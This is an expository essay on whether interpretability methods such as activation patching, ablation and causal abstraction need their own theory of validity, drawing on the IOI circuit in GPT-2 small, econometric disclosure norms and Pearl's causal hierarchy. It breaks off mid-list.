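# Whether interpretability methods need their own theory of validity

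## What patching and ablation do, and what a theory of their validity would state

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a neural network's behaviour by how its internal parts work. Much of their evidence comes from interventions, in which they run a network on some text, change something inside it during the run, and see how the output changes. *Activation patching* replaces an internal value with the value that the same part of the network took on another input. *Ablation* removes a part's contribution, for instance by setting it to zero. If the output changes, researchers infer that the part was involved in producing it, and they often draw the stronger conclusion that the part has a specific function, such as storing a fact or copying a name.

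Researchers disagree about what justifies that inference. The methods may or may not need their own theory, separate from any theory of how networks work, that states what they measure and under which conditions. The disagreement depends on details of the procedures and of the networks they act on.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with two kinds of component. *Attention heads* move information between positions in the text. At each position, a head assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones (it "attends" to them) and takes information mainly from those with high weights. *MLP layers* (multi-layer perceptrons) work on each position separately.

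Each component adds its output to a running sum, the *residual stream*, from which all later components read. For one layer:

stream after = stream before + outputs of the heads + output of the MLP

Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can remove one term or replace it with another. But later components take the altered sum as input and transform it nonlinearly, so a replacement in layer 3 can change what every later component computes.

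After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The exponentials of the logits, scaled so that they add up to one, are the model's probabilities for the next token.

The standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues tested GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, on indirect object identification (IOI). Given a sentence such as "John and Mary went to the shop; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, instead of "John", the subject. Their main measure was the *logit difference*, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences the difference averaged 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name, and the model preferred the right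 name 99.3% of the time.

When the logit difference disagrees with other measures, such as the probability of the right answer, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference most. It isolates the choice between the two names, because a component that raises both names' logits equally leaves it unchanged. It is also close to linear in the residual stream, so a component that adds 1 to the difference counts for 1 whatever the other components contribute. By contrast, adding 2 to a single logit can shift a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where the probability started.

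### A patching experiment, step by step

For IOI, Nanda (2023), in *Attribution Patching*, uses this pair of prompts:

- Clean: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" (right answer: "Mary")
- Corrupted: "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the bag to" (right answer: "John")

Only one token differs. The metric is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" for both prompts, so it should be positive on the clean prompt and negative on the corrupted one. The experiment then takes three runs, as Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it:

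1. In the clean run, the researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and stores the outputs of its components.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt and records the logit difference.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites the output of one component with its stored clean value. Everything downstream recomputes from the altered stream.

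A normalised score places the result on a scale between the two unpatched runs, with LD for logit difference:

score = [LD(patched) − LD(corrupted)] / [LD(clean) − LD(corrupted)]

A score of 0 means that the patch had no effect, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean behaviour. Suppose the clean run gives 3.5, the corrupted run −3.5 and the patched run −1.4. The patch has recovered 2.1 of the 7 logits between the clean and corrupted runs, so its score is 0.3. The researcher repeats this for each component and averages over many prompt pairs to map where patching has an effect. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) still applies this formula, averaged over 200 pairs, to transformers that predict the rank of elliptic curves.

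Some scores follow from the architecture alone. Patching the residual stream before the first layer, at the one position where Nanda's two prompts differ, turns the corrupted prompt into the clean one, so the score is exactly 1. Patching any earlier position gives exactly 0, because attention heads cannot attend to later positions and the two runs are identical there. After the last layer, only the final position affects the score, and patching it gives 1 again. Patching between the first and last layers can show at which layers, and through which heads, information travels from the third name, the one that differs, to the end of the sentence.

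Researchers call this direction, from clean to corrupted, *denoising*. In *noising* they copy corrupted values into the clean run and measure how much of the logit difference disappears. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, write *a* for the clean input, *a′* for the corrupted one, *M* for the component and *Y* for the output:

denoising effect = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

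noising effect = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

Both lines swap the same two values of *M*, but the rest of the network processes the corrupted prompt in one case and the clean prompt in the other.

Denoising (restoring a component in a corrupted run) and noising (corrupting a component in a clean run) can give very different results, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with two logic gates. In an AND gate, component C produces the right output only if A and B both supply the right signal. Restoring A alone doesn't restore the behaviour, because B is still wrong, but corrupting A alone breaks it. In an OR gate, C needs only one of the two, so restoring either is enough, and corrupting either alone does no harm. This is why researchers usually say that denoising finds components sufficient to restore a behaviour and noising finds components necessary to maintain it. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library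 for studying reward models (networks that score a language model's answers), labels its two patching directions the same way.

The result of patching also depends on the corrupted prompt, because patching traces only the differences between the two prompts. Both of Nanda's prompts repeat a name. A component that detects only that some name has occurred twice therefore takes the same value in both runs, and patching it has no effect, however much the model relies on it. If the second clause names a third person, such as "Charlie", no name is repeated and patching can reveal such a component. Some studies corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the vectors of its key tokens. Zhang and Nanda advise against this. They found that noise and name replacement identify different heads on the IOI task, and they suspect that noise pushes the network into states that ordinary text does not produce.

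### Ablation

Ablation does not require a matched pair of prompts. Its variants differ in what takes the place of the removed contribution.

*Zero ablation* sets the component's output to zero. Wang and colleagues tried it and got noisy results. They point out that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may rely on an earlier one's average output as a constant offset, so zeroing that output disturbs more than the behaviour under study.

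*Mean ablation* replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of inputs. This removes information that varies across the set and keeps information that is constant, so the choice of set determines what is removed. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three different names, because an average over ordinary IOI sentences would have preserved the information that a name occurs twice. They also averaged separately for each sentence template to keep grammatical information.

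*Resample ablation* inserts the component's value from one other input. This is the same operation as noising, which is one reason patching and ablation are hard to distinguish in practice. Unlike an average, the inserted value is one the component produces on some input.

A further option is to edit the weights, the parameters that training has fixed. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, works out the case of a single attention head. On input *x* the head writes W·a(x) into the residual stream, where W is its output matrix and a(x) is what it has gathered from the text. Removing one direction *u* (a vector of length 1) from the matrix, so that W becomes W(I − uuᵀ), subtracts exactly one term from what the head writes:

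(Wu)·⟨u, a(x)⟩

On any one prompt, a researcher could get the same result by subtracting that vector from the head's output. But the weight edit also applies to every later prompt, while a patch alters a single run. Khemais proves that patching and weight edits can lead to different conclusions about whether a component matters. Results also change with the type of ablation.

### The IOI circuit

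Wang and colleagues used these tools to look for a *circuit*, a subset of the network's components that carries out a given behaviour. They used *path patching*, a variant in which the swapped value reaches only chosen later components while the others still receive the original. They worked backwards from the output, starting with the heads that act directly on the logits, then the heads that act on those, and so on. They found a circuit of 26 of the 144 heads, in seven classes. By their account, these heads together find the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

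| Class | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal its position |
| Induction heads | 4 | Supply the same signal by another route, using the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the end of the sentence, turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
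| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Write against the name they attend to, which lowers the logit difference |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Contribute to the output once the name movers are gone |

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference surprisingly fell by only 5%. Backup heads, which had made little difference until then, now wrote the right name. The eight that Wang and colleagues selected are a mixed group, and only four behave much like name movers. They guessed that the backup heads arose from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so encourages redundancy, but they did not test this.

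Redundancy of this kind makes single scores hard to interpret. Over 1,000 prompt pairs, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that denoising head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9), one of the name movers, raises the logit difference by 2.575, the largest effect of any head in the model. Noising the same head lowers the logit difference by only 0.294, the twelfth-largest effect, because a noising score also includes the head's interactions with the rest of the network.

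To check the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues measured its *faithfulness*, meaning how much of the network's behaviour survives when a researcher ablates everything outside the circuit. Under mean ablation, the circuit's logit difference came within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, which is the source of the much-quoted 87% figure. However, they ablated only attention heads and left all the MLP layers running. In early trials, the model could still do the task without any single MLP after the first, but it could not do the task at all when they ablated every MLP after the first.

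*Interpretability in the Wild* also tests its circuit for *completeness*, because a faithful circuit can leave out part of the mechanism. If a model contains two redundant circuits, either of which can do the task, each is faithful but incomplete. The test removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then compares what remains. The two stayed close when heads were removed at random or a class at a time, but a search for the worst case found sets of heads that left their logit differences as much as 3.09 apart, which is 87% of the full model's original logit difference. A smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads, came within 0.1 of the full model, so it was more faithful than the proposed circuit, but even random and class-by-class removals showed that it was incomplete.

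GPT-2 small is very small by 2026 standards, and the circuit now matters mainly as the test case on which later critics worked out their objections. Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe it as the most common benchmark for methods that locate behaviour in a network, and as the nearest thing to a known right answer in a realistic language model. One reason they give is that Wang and colleagues found it by hand and ablated whole groups of heads, whereas later studies mostly rank heads one at a time. Researchers still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for GPT-2 small, well below the 99.3% above, presumably because it counts an answer as right only when "Mary" beats every other token, not just "John".

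### Theory of the method, theory of the network

Computing a number like 87% is easier than saying what it measures. A *theory of a method* would state what quantity the procedure measures, under which conditions it does so, and how far off the result is when those conditions fail.

A kitchen scale has a theory of validity. The scale measures how hard its load presses on the plate and displays this as a mass. The display is right if the scale is level and still, in the gravity it was calibrated for. In a lift accelerating upwards at one metre per second squared, it reads about 10% too high. A cook can know all this without knowing whether the bowl holds flour or sugar, or why dough rises, because those questions belong to a theory of the thing being weighed.

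The counterpart in interpretability is a *theory of the network*, which explains how a trained network represents and computes, and why training made it work that way. The three-step procedure for picking out "Mary" would be a tiny piece of such a theory, as would the guess about dropout.

A theory of patching modelled on the theory of the scale would first define the quantity to be estimated, which statisticians call the *estimand*. This might be the average change in logit difference when one head takes its value from another prompt. The theory would then state the conditions under which that change equals what the researcher wants to know, such as how much the head itself contributes to the behaviour. Those conditions could fail if backup heads take over, and the theory would have to give the size of the resulting error in logits. Although the theory of the scale uses mechanics and no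 facts about flour, a theory of patching may not be able to do without an account of the network.

One view is that interpretability needs theories of its methods, developed separately from any theory of the network. Another is that a method is valid only relative to a theory of how the network represents and computes. Others hold that researchers can do without either kind of theory and should judge a method by whether its explanations pass tests and prove useful in practice.

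## The case for a separate theory of the methods

Wang and colleagues' circuit keeps about 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference when they ablate all the attention heads outside it. Nobody disputes that figure, but what it is evidence for is less clear. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that the support such a figure gives a causal claim is undetermined until the researchers making the claim state which quantity they want to measure and what must be true of the network and the experiment for the figure to measure it.

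They sum this up as "Validation is not identification." Faithfulness is a *validation metric*, a score for how well an explanation agrees with the network's behaviour under some test. In statistics, data *identify* a causal quantity if, given the stated assumptions, an unlimited supply of such data would leave only one possible value for it. If a network has two redundant circuits, both would score well on faithfulness, and another 100,000 test sentences would make the scores more precise without showing which circuit the network normally relies on. To find out, a researcher needs evidence beyond the score, such as evidence that no other route is active.

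A researcher can state the condition "no other route is active" and look for violations without knowing how the network represents names or why training produced the circuit. Supporters of this view therefore think a theory of the methods can be separate from a theory of the network.

A causal claim logically requires its assumptions to hold, but it doesn't require anyone to write them down, so Lin and Liu overstate their case when they call disclosure a logical requirement. The better reason to disclose assumptions is practical, since readers can't challenge those they don't know about. Lin and Liu give two examples of critics who had to work out for themselves what earlier researchers had assumed. Makelov and colleagues showed that patching a direction in activation space can change behaviour even though the behaviour does not normally depend on that direction. Leask and colleagues compared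 dictionaries of "features" extracted from the same model and found that about a third of the features in a larger dictionary were missing from a smaller one.

### The precedent of econometrics

Lin and Liu take their model from econometrics. Suppose people who attended a training course earn more than people who didn't. An economist who credits the course has to consider that the people who signed up might have been more ambitious. One standard assumption, *unconfoundedness*, is that among people with the same recorded characteristics, attendance is unrelated to what each would have earned with or without the course. Another is that one person's attendance doesn't affect anyone else's earnings. Economists state such assumptions near the start of a paper, and their colleagues argue about whether the assumptions are true.

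*The necessity of construct and external validity for deductive causal inference* (Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel, 2025) describes how this practice came to dominate quantitative social science. In what economists call the Credibility Revolution, a causal claim counts as credible when it follows deductively from the evidence and openly stated assumptions. Two of the movement's leading figures, Joshua Angrist and Guido Imbens, won the Nobel prize in economics in 2021. Economists still disagree about causes, and Lin and Liu don't expect interpretability researchers to agree either. They want the field to adopt the habit of stating assumptions, with each researcher free to choose a formal framework.

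The assumptions don't carry over so easily. Economists worry about confounding because they usually can't decide who gets the treatment. An interpretability researcher sets the activation directly and reruns the same network on the same prompt, so hidden differences between treated and untreated cases are hardly a problem. The larger problem is that the rest of the network recomputes in response to the change and may compensate for it, as GPT-2 small's backup heads do. This is closer to the worry that one person's treatment affects another's outcome.

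### What each method takes for granted

For activation patching, Lin and Liu list three assumptions:

- *Circuit completeness*: the components under study account for all the causal pathways to the behaviour.
- *Pathway exclusivity*: the patch does not activate parallel circuits that would otherwise have stayed dormant.
- *Metric sufficiency*: the measured output, such as the logit difference, reflects the causal property the researcher cares about.

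The interpretation of an ablation can depend heavily on the assumption of pathway exclusivity. When Wang and colleagues ablated the name mover heads in the IOI circuit, performance dropped only slightly because backup heads compensated. Anyone who assumed pathway exclusivity would have wrongly concluded that the name movers hardly matter.

Lin and Liu do the same for three other families of methods. *Sparse autoencoders* are small networks trained to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few features, which are directions from a large dictionary. In *causal abstraction*, researchers write a simple algorithm and search for parts of the network that behave like the algorithm's variables when values are swapped between runs. In *probing*, they train a simple classifier to predict a concept from the activations, then use an ablation to test whether the network uses that concept.

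| Method | Usual evidence | Assumptions behind the causal claim |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Activating a feature changes behaviour | The dictionary matches the model's own features and is not an arbitrary rotation of them; features don't split into simpler ones; each stands for one concept; together they cover everything causally relevant |
| Causal abstraction | A high alignment score | The match between network and algorithm survives interventions; the search found a real match and not an artefact of optimisation |
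| Probing with ablation | The size of the ablation effect | The concept sits in a few neurons or a small subspace; ablation removes all of it; the change in behaviour reflects that concept |

The assumptions a researcher needs depend on the claim as well as the method, so these lists aren't fixed, and Lin and Liu don't intend them to be. For example, "These 26 heads are how GPT-2 small does the task" requires circuit completeness, but "Patching head 9.9 raises the logit difference on these prompts" doesn't, because it isn't a claim about other pathways.

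### The audits

Lin and Liu audited ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing, including *Interpretability in the Wild*, to find out whether researchers already state such assumptions. They chose the papers deliberately, and one coder classified them after searching the main texts. None had a section devoted to identification assumptions. Six discussed assumptions in part, and four did not state any. In five papers, the coder found what Lin and Liu call validation metric substitution, which means presenting a score such as faithfulness as causal support without saying what would make it so. Three more did this partly. The remaining two kept validation and identification separate, and both were critiques of existing methods.

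In a second audit, two people independently coded 30 papers. Depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements, 19 or 26 of the papers substituted a validation metric. On the stricter count, all six sparse autoencoder papers and all three causal abstraction papers did so, but only two of the seven activation patching papers did. Lin and Liu think earlier work on patching illusions has made activation patching researchers more careful.

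The coders agreed more on some questions than on others. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

| What the coders judged | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Type of causal claim in the abstract | 80% | 0.56 |
| Disclosure of assumptions | 57% | 0.26 |
| Presence of a test that could refute the claim | 77% | 0.52 |
| Substitution of a validation metric | 77% | 0.43 |

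When another coder went through the 30 papers again, agreement with the earlier verdicts on disclosure was close to chance, with a kappa of 0.08. Lin and Liu argue that this low agreement supports their case, because clear statements of assumptions would have been easy to recognise. That may be so, but the low agreement could equally mean that their category "partial discussion" is too vague to apply consistently.

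The coders in the larger audit saw only titles, abstracts, venues, years and research areas. Lin and Liu report that none of the 30 papers has a dedicated section on assumptions and treat this as their firmest result, but the coders couldn't tell from an abstract whether a paper has such a section. Only the ten-paper audit provides evidence on this.

The audits used small samples that their authors picked, so they show only that the practice occurs in prominent papers from several research areas. Lin and Liu acknowledge that such samples can't show how common it is. The audits also don't show that the papers' conclusions are wrong. Testing that would take a different study, perhaps one comparing how often later work overturns papers that do and don't state their assumptions.

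### Estimands and Pearl's three levels

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, start from the claim instead of the method. They want each study to name its estimand, along with two other things:

- the *intervention class*, the manipulations needed to estimate that quantity;
- the *equivalence class*, all the hypotheses that the available evidence cannot tell apart.

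Two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised, can illustrate an equivalence class. Looking at them or weighing them won't reveal the difference, so they stay in the same class until someone tests them with a magnet. Likewise, if two accounts of a network predict the same result for every patch tried so far, repeating those patches won't support one account over the other.

The purpose determines how small the equivalence class needs to be. According to Joshi and colleagues, finding the subspace that holds a concept may be enough to steer a model's behaviour, but editing a single fact requires identifying individual elements within that subspace.

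Claims can be matched to evidence using a three-level hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which evidence from one level does not by itself justify claims at a higher one. At the lowest level, *association*, a researcher only observes. A probe that reads the sentiment of a text from layer 12 with 92% accuracy shows that the information is available there, but the network may never use it. At the next level, *intervention*, the researcher changes something. Patching head 9.6, one of the name-mover heads, can show that the head affects the output under the tested conditions. It doesn't show that the result holds for all similar prompts, or that the head is the only mechanism, since other pathways may do the same job. The highest level, *counterfactual*, concerns what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different.

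The counterfactual level fits neural networks less well than the other two. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and someone asks what it would have answered if layer 5 had held its activation from "The Colosseum is in". Pearl's procedure first infers the unobserved factors behind the original run, then changes the activation and predicts the outcome with those factors fixed. For a patient or an economy, that inference is the hard part. In an ordinary run of a network, though, the prompt and the weights determine every activation, so a researcher can rerun the same prompt with the new activation and observe the answer. Joshi and colleagues leave open when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide in transformers, but patching seems to fully answer a question about one prompt and one fully specified replacement. Rerunning that one patch doesn't show whether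 another pathway would have served equally well.

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues also examined how researchers word their claims. For 186 claims from 50 papers, they compared the level of evidence the method provides with the level the claim's wording suggests. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% used wording above the level of the evidence. The figure was 47% when they excluded cases that rested only on conventional phrasing. A typical example is describing a patching result as "the circuit".

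Language models did most of the labelling, under human oversight. When Joshi and colleagues gave the same claims to seven models, the share labelled as overstated ranged from 34% to 66%, and the models' agreement on the level of the wording fell below the threshold set in advance. The labels depend heavily on how one interprets a verb. The coding rules place "encodes" at the counterfactual level, so they count a probing study that uses the word as overstating by two levels. But the checklist for authors treats "X encodes Y" as a claim of association, which the same study would support. Joshi and colleagues say that the pilot measures the risk of misreading and should not count as evidence that the findings are unreliable.

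### The disclosure norm applied to the IOI study

Lin and Liu's norm has five parts. They might read as follows for the IOI study, given the results that Wang and colleagues reported.

1. *Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal.* It is: on sentences built from a set of templates, 26 attention heads carry out indirect object identification in GPT-2 small.
2. *Name the identification strategy.* Path patching selects the heads. Mean ablation of all the other heads then tests them together. The estimand is the average logit difference that remains, compared with that of the full model.
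3. *List the assumptions, with reasons and evidence.* The 26 heads exhaust the pathways for the task. Ablating a head does not bring dormant heads into play. The logit difference captures what "doing the task" means. A further assumption, which is not on Lin and Liu's list, is that the MLP layers do no work specific to the task, since Wang and colleagues left them running.
4. *For each core assumption, give a test, a sensitivity analysis or a finding that would count against it.* Dormant heads do come into play, as the backup heads show. Completeness is doubtful, because a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal left the circuit and the full model 3.09 logits apart. The logit difference compares only two names, so it would miss cases where the model prefers some third word.
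5. *Explain how the conclusions change if an assumption fails.* Where backup heads take over, the effect of ablating a head understates its contribution to the intact network. If the 26 heads are not exhaustive, "the circuit" becomes "a circuit". The 87% stands either way, as a fact about this set of heads under this kind of ablation.

Lin and Liu give a shorter version of this example, with some errors. They write that Wang and colleagues patched 10 heads, though the circuit has 26. They also fault Wang and colleagues for ignoring a concern about parallel pathways, but by Lin and Liu's own account, Makelov and colleagues raised that concern a year after the original study. Wang and colleagues had already reported the backup heads and tested for completeness.

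*Interpretability in the Wild* already contained most of what the norm requires, but scattered and under other names. The norm would also have required the paper to connect each result with a claim. Readers can easily dismiss a gap of 3.09 logits as one more robustness check, but it would be harder to overlook next to the sentence "these heads exhaust the pathways".

### Is a list of assumptions a theory?

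A theory of a method should also give the size of the error when a condition fails, as the theory of the kitchen scale does for a scale in an accelerating lift. Someone told that "pathway exclusivity may fail" learns that the reading may be wrong, but not by how many logits or in which direction.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, similarly argue that the field still lacks a general logic for getting from experimental results to claims about mechanisms. They cite Joshi and colleagues among recent attempts to address the problem. Their main worry is that an intervention can show that a component matters without showing what it does. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts singing, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden intervention disturbs other circuits downstream, so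 its effect doesn't reliably show what the region itself does. Hu and colleagues recommend stating what operation a component is supposed to perform, then deriving which downstream quantities should change and which should stay the same. This is good advice for designing experiments, but it doesn't provide error sizes either.

Other work comes closer to what the scale has. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2025) borrows from program analysis, a branch of computer science that derives approximate descriptions of what software does. It sets out axioms that a description of a network must satisfy to count as a mechanistic interpretation, then applies them to a known study and to a transformer that solves a standard logic problem. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) works out which claims about mechanism can be certified with a finite number of experiments, and how many experiments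 they require. For claims about circuits, that number grows with the inverse square of the gap between the true value and the threshold in the claim, so halving the gap quadruples the number of experiments.

Joshi and colleagues give the example of a sparse autoencoder variant that some of them had developed earlier. It learns from pairs of texts that differ in several concepts, and it provably recovers those concepts, up to their order and scale, if they vary enough across the pairs. A researcher can therefore predict before training that the method can't separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together. Interventions are still needed to find out whether the model computes with the recovered concepts, because the theorem covers only what the method recovers.

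Parts of a theory therefore exist for particular procedures and claims. For activation patching, one can at least derive what the procedure measures and compare it with a component's own effect. Lin and Liu's norm is more modest than such a theory. They ask authors to disclose only the assumptions that their experiments already need, which is also their answer to people who find formal disclosure premature.

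They foresee that authors might fill the new section with boilerplate, and they want reviewers to distinguish real tests from empty ones. A tool may be able to do part of that checking. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) describes one that compares a circuit explanation with a checklist. A toy version of the IOI circuit met most of the criteria. It failed two because nobody had repeated the search from several starting points or explored what happens when two parts of the circuit tie for removal. Either failure could mean that the circuit is one of several equally good ones.

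Authors can also avoid the norm by making no causal claims, since it applies only to those. Lin and Liu accept this and tell researchers who regard their work as engineering to describe their results without causal language. Some researchers already seem to do so. In Joshi and colleagues' pilot study, papers on practical applications had the lowest average rate of overstated wording, 35%, against 64% for papers on circuit discovery.

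### What the cause is called, and where it acts

Even a complete statement of the identification assumptions leaves something out. Esterling and colleagues illustrate this with an invented study that has no statistical errors. A court in Riverside County, California, sends reminders to people summoned for jury duty. Half, chosen at random, get an ordinary postcard, and the other half get one that threatens fines or imprisonment. Turnout is 10% higher in the second group, so the researchers announce that "enforcement messages cause juror turnout". They repeat the experiment in neighboring Orange County, which is richer, and find no effect.

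Because the postcards were assigned at random, we can tell that something about the second one raised turnout in Riverside. But that card also had more text and a different tone, and either could have caused the increase. The court clerk might also have counted valid excuses as attendance. Whatever the cause was, it evidently depended on some condition that Orange County lacks.

Esterling and colleagues write the general form of such a claim as "α causes β in γ". The claim has *internal validity* if there is a real causal relation of the claimed kind, *construct validity* if α and β are the right names for the cause and the effect, and *external validity* if γ correctly describes the conditions. Identification in the textbook sense secures only internal validity. A researcher who stops there can say only that whatever they did affected whatever they measured in that one place. Construct and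 external validity need further assumptions, which Esterling and colleagues think have to come from theory and knowledge of the subject.

A patch replaces a head's whole output, a vector of hundreds of numbers that may carry a name, the name's position in the sentence and other information. If every assumption on Lin and Liu's list holds and patching head 9.9 restores the right answer, we can conclude only that something in that vector matters on those prompts. To justify calling the head a "name mover", Wang and colleagues also had to show that it attends to the name and copies it to the output, which are findings about how the network works.

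The conditions under which a mechanistic claim holds are also difficult to establish. Joshi and colleagues point to *transportability*, a branch of causal inference that specifies when an effect measured in one setting holds in another. Applying it to two networks requires knowing how they differ, which is largely a question about their internals. *FlyHack* (2026), a study of mechanistic claims about an artificial visual network whose wiring follows that of a fly's brain, found that the size of an effect depended on the choice of intervention. The circuits it found also varied between trained copies of the network. It recommends stating the model family, intervention, circuit representation and trained copy for which a claim holds.

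Defenders of a separate theory can answer that a kitchen scale is useful even though it can't tell flour from sugar. A theory of patching could likewise guarantee the size of an effect for a stated network, set of prompts and intervention, and leave it to others to name what the component does. This answer works, but most people want interpretability to provide conclusions like "name mover" and "stores this fact", and a theory of the method alone would not establish them.

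## The case that a method's validity rests on a theory of the network

Most of the assumptions that Lin and Liu want researchers to disclose are about the network. "Patching this head doesn't activate a dormant circuit" is a claim about GPT-2 small, and it could hold there but not in another model. Someone who thinks that validity rests on a theory of the network can therefore fully accept the disclosure norm and still ask how anyone would know whether the disclosed assumptions are true.

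Four conditions of this kind matter for most of the methods:

- *Additive contributions.* Components affect the output more or less independently. A patch measures a component's own effect only if the rest of the network responds in a nearly affine way, that is, in proportion to the change.
- *Linear encoding.* A concept corresponds to a direction, or a flat subspace, in the space of activations. Linear probes and sparse autoencoders may miss a concept that the network stores in some other form.
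- *Modular parts.* The network's workings divide along the lines where researchers cut it, for instance between attention heads, so that swapping one part leaves the others doing their usual jobs.
- *Little redundancy.* No other part takes over when one part fails, as the backup heads do in GPT-2 small.

Researchers can test the conditions, but only up to a point. Ablating the heads of GPT-2 small in pairs, to see which ones compensate for each other, would take 10,296 ablations, which is feasible. But redundancy can involve more than two heads, and the 144 heads form about 2 × 10⁴³ different subsets. Researchers therefore have to choose which subsets to try, and a good choice relies on some idea of how redundancy arises, such as that a backup head writes the same name as the head it replaces. They also have to assume that heads are the right units. If the backup is in a few directions of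 an MLP layer, a search over heads won't find it.

So the argument requires only that a finite set of interventions can't establish general conditions like these unless the researcher already assumes something about how the network is organised. It doesn't require a complete theory of deep learning.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) conclude in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that interpretability cannot be "devoid of theory". Their main example is the sparse autoencoder, which seems to find features without human guidance. They argue that anyone who uses one is committed to the theory that features are linear and sparse (only a few are active at a time). Choosing between designs adds another commitment, because some popular designs suit only networks in which a feature is rarely both weakly active and important. They also cite a machine learning result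 that no unsupervised method can separate data into its underlying factors without assuming something about the data's structure.

Some of what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call theory has little to do with the network, such as the concepts and expectations of the person who reads the explanation. Those would matter even if the network were completely understood. A researcher can also bet that features are sparse without believing it, train a sparse autoencoder, and see whether the features it finds predict anything. If they don't, the researcher won't know whether the bet was wrong or the training went badly.

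### Causal abstraction

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) presents a framework in which researchers have to write down their hypothesis about the network before they intervene. The paper asks when a simple algorithm faithfully describes a network whose every weight and activation is already known. Its aim is to rule out "just-so" stories that have no connection to the network's internal workings.

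*Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), the journal version of the same work, illustrates the idea with a small task. The input is two pairs of shapes. The answer is True if both pairs match or if neither does, and False otherwise. An obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables:

Y₁ = (shape 1 is the same as shape 2)

Y₂ = (shape 3 is the same as shape 4)

answer = (Y₁ is the same as Y₂)

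The hypothesis is that a given network computes the answer in this way. To make it testable, the researcher specifies an *alignment*, which assigns each variable its own group of neurons and says which activations stand for which value. Neurons left over belong to no variable. The test is an *interchange intervention*:

1. Choose a base input, such as pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square. Here Y₁ is True and Y₂ is False, so the answer is False.
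2. Choose a source input, such as square, pentagon, triangle, triangle. Here Y₁ is False and Y₂ is True, so the answer is again False.
3. In the algorithm, keep the base input but give Y₂ its value from the source. Both variables are now True, so the algorithm predicts True.
4. In the network, run the base input but give the neurons aligned with Y₂ their activations from the source run. Compare the network's answer with the prediction.

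Both inputs give False on their own, so the network's ordinary behaviour on them wouldn't lead anyone to expect True after the swap. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. Geiger and his co-authors built a network by hand to follow the algorithm, with four neurons for each variable, and confirmed that it agrees with the algorithm on every swap, including all 531,441 cases in which both variables take their values from other inputs.

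The causal abstraction framework treats an ordinary activation patching study as a test of a very simple algorithm in which the input affects the output through the patched component. An ablation study tests an even simpler one, whose middle variable records only whether the component is intact. This is why, as *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability* points out, an ablation can show whether a network uses a concept but not how. A researcher who patches an attention head without writing down an algorithm is still testing a simple hypothesis about the network.

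In a trained network, the variables rarely line up with separate neurons. Suppose a network stores two binary inputs in two neurons, but rotated by 20 degrees, so that each neuron holds a mixture of both. Patching one neuron then changes part of each input. If the researcher rotates the coordinates back, each axis carries one input, and each input can be swapped separately. *Distributed alignment search* learns such a rotation for a layer's activations. It swaps some of the rotated coordinates between runs, rotates back, and runs the rest of the network. The rotation is trained to make the network's answers match the algorithm's as often as possible.

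A rotation is enough to separate the variables if the network encodes them linearly. *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability* does not build linearity into its framework, because some small recurrent networks seem to use encodings that no rotation can separate. The framework allows any reversible map from activations to new coordinates and treats the choice of coordinates as a hypothesis that experiments can refute.

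### Any network, any algorithm

That freedom turns out to be a problem. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task is a valid abstraction of any network that solves the task. The proof covers swaps of values that actual inputs can produce, which are the swaps researchers use in practice. It rests on five assumptions:

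- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer, so the network loses no information about its input.
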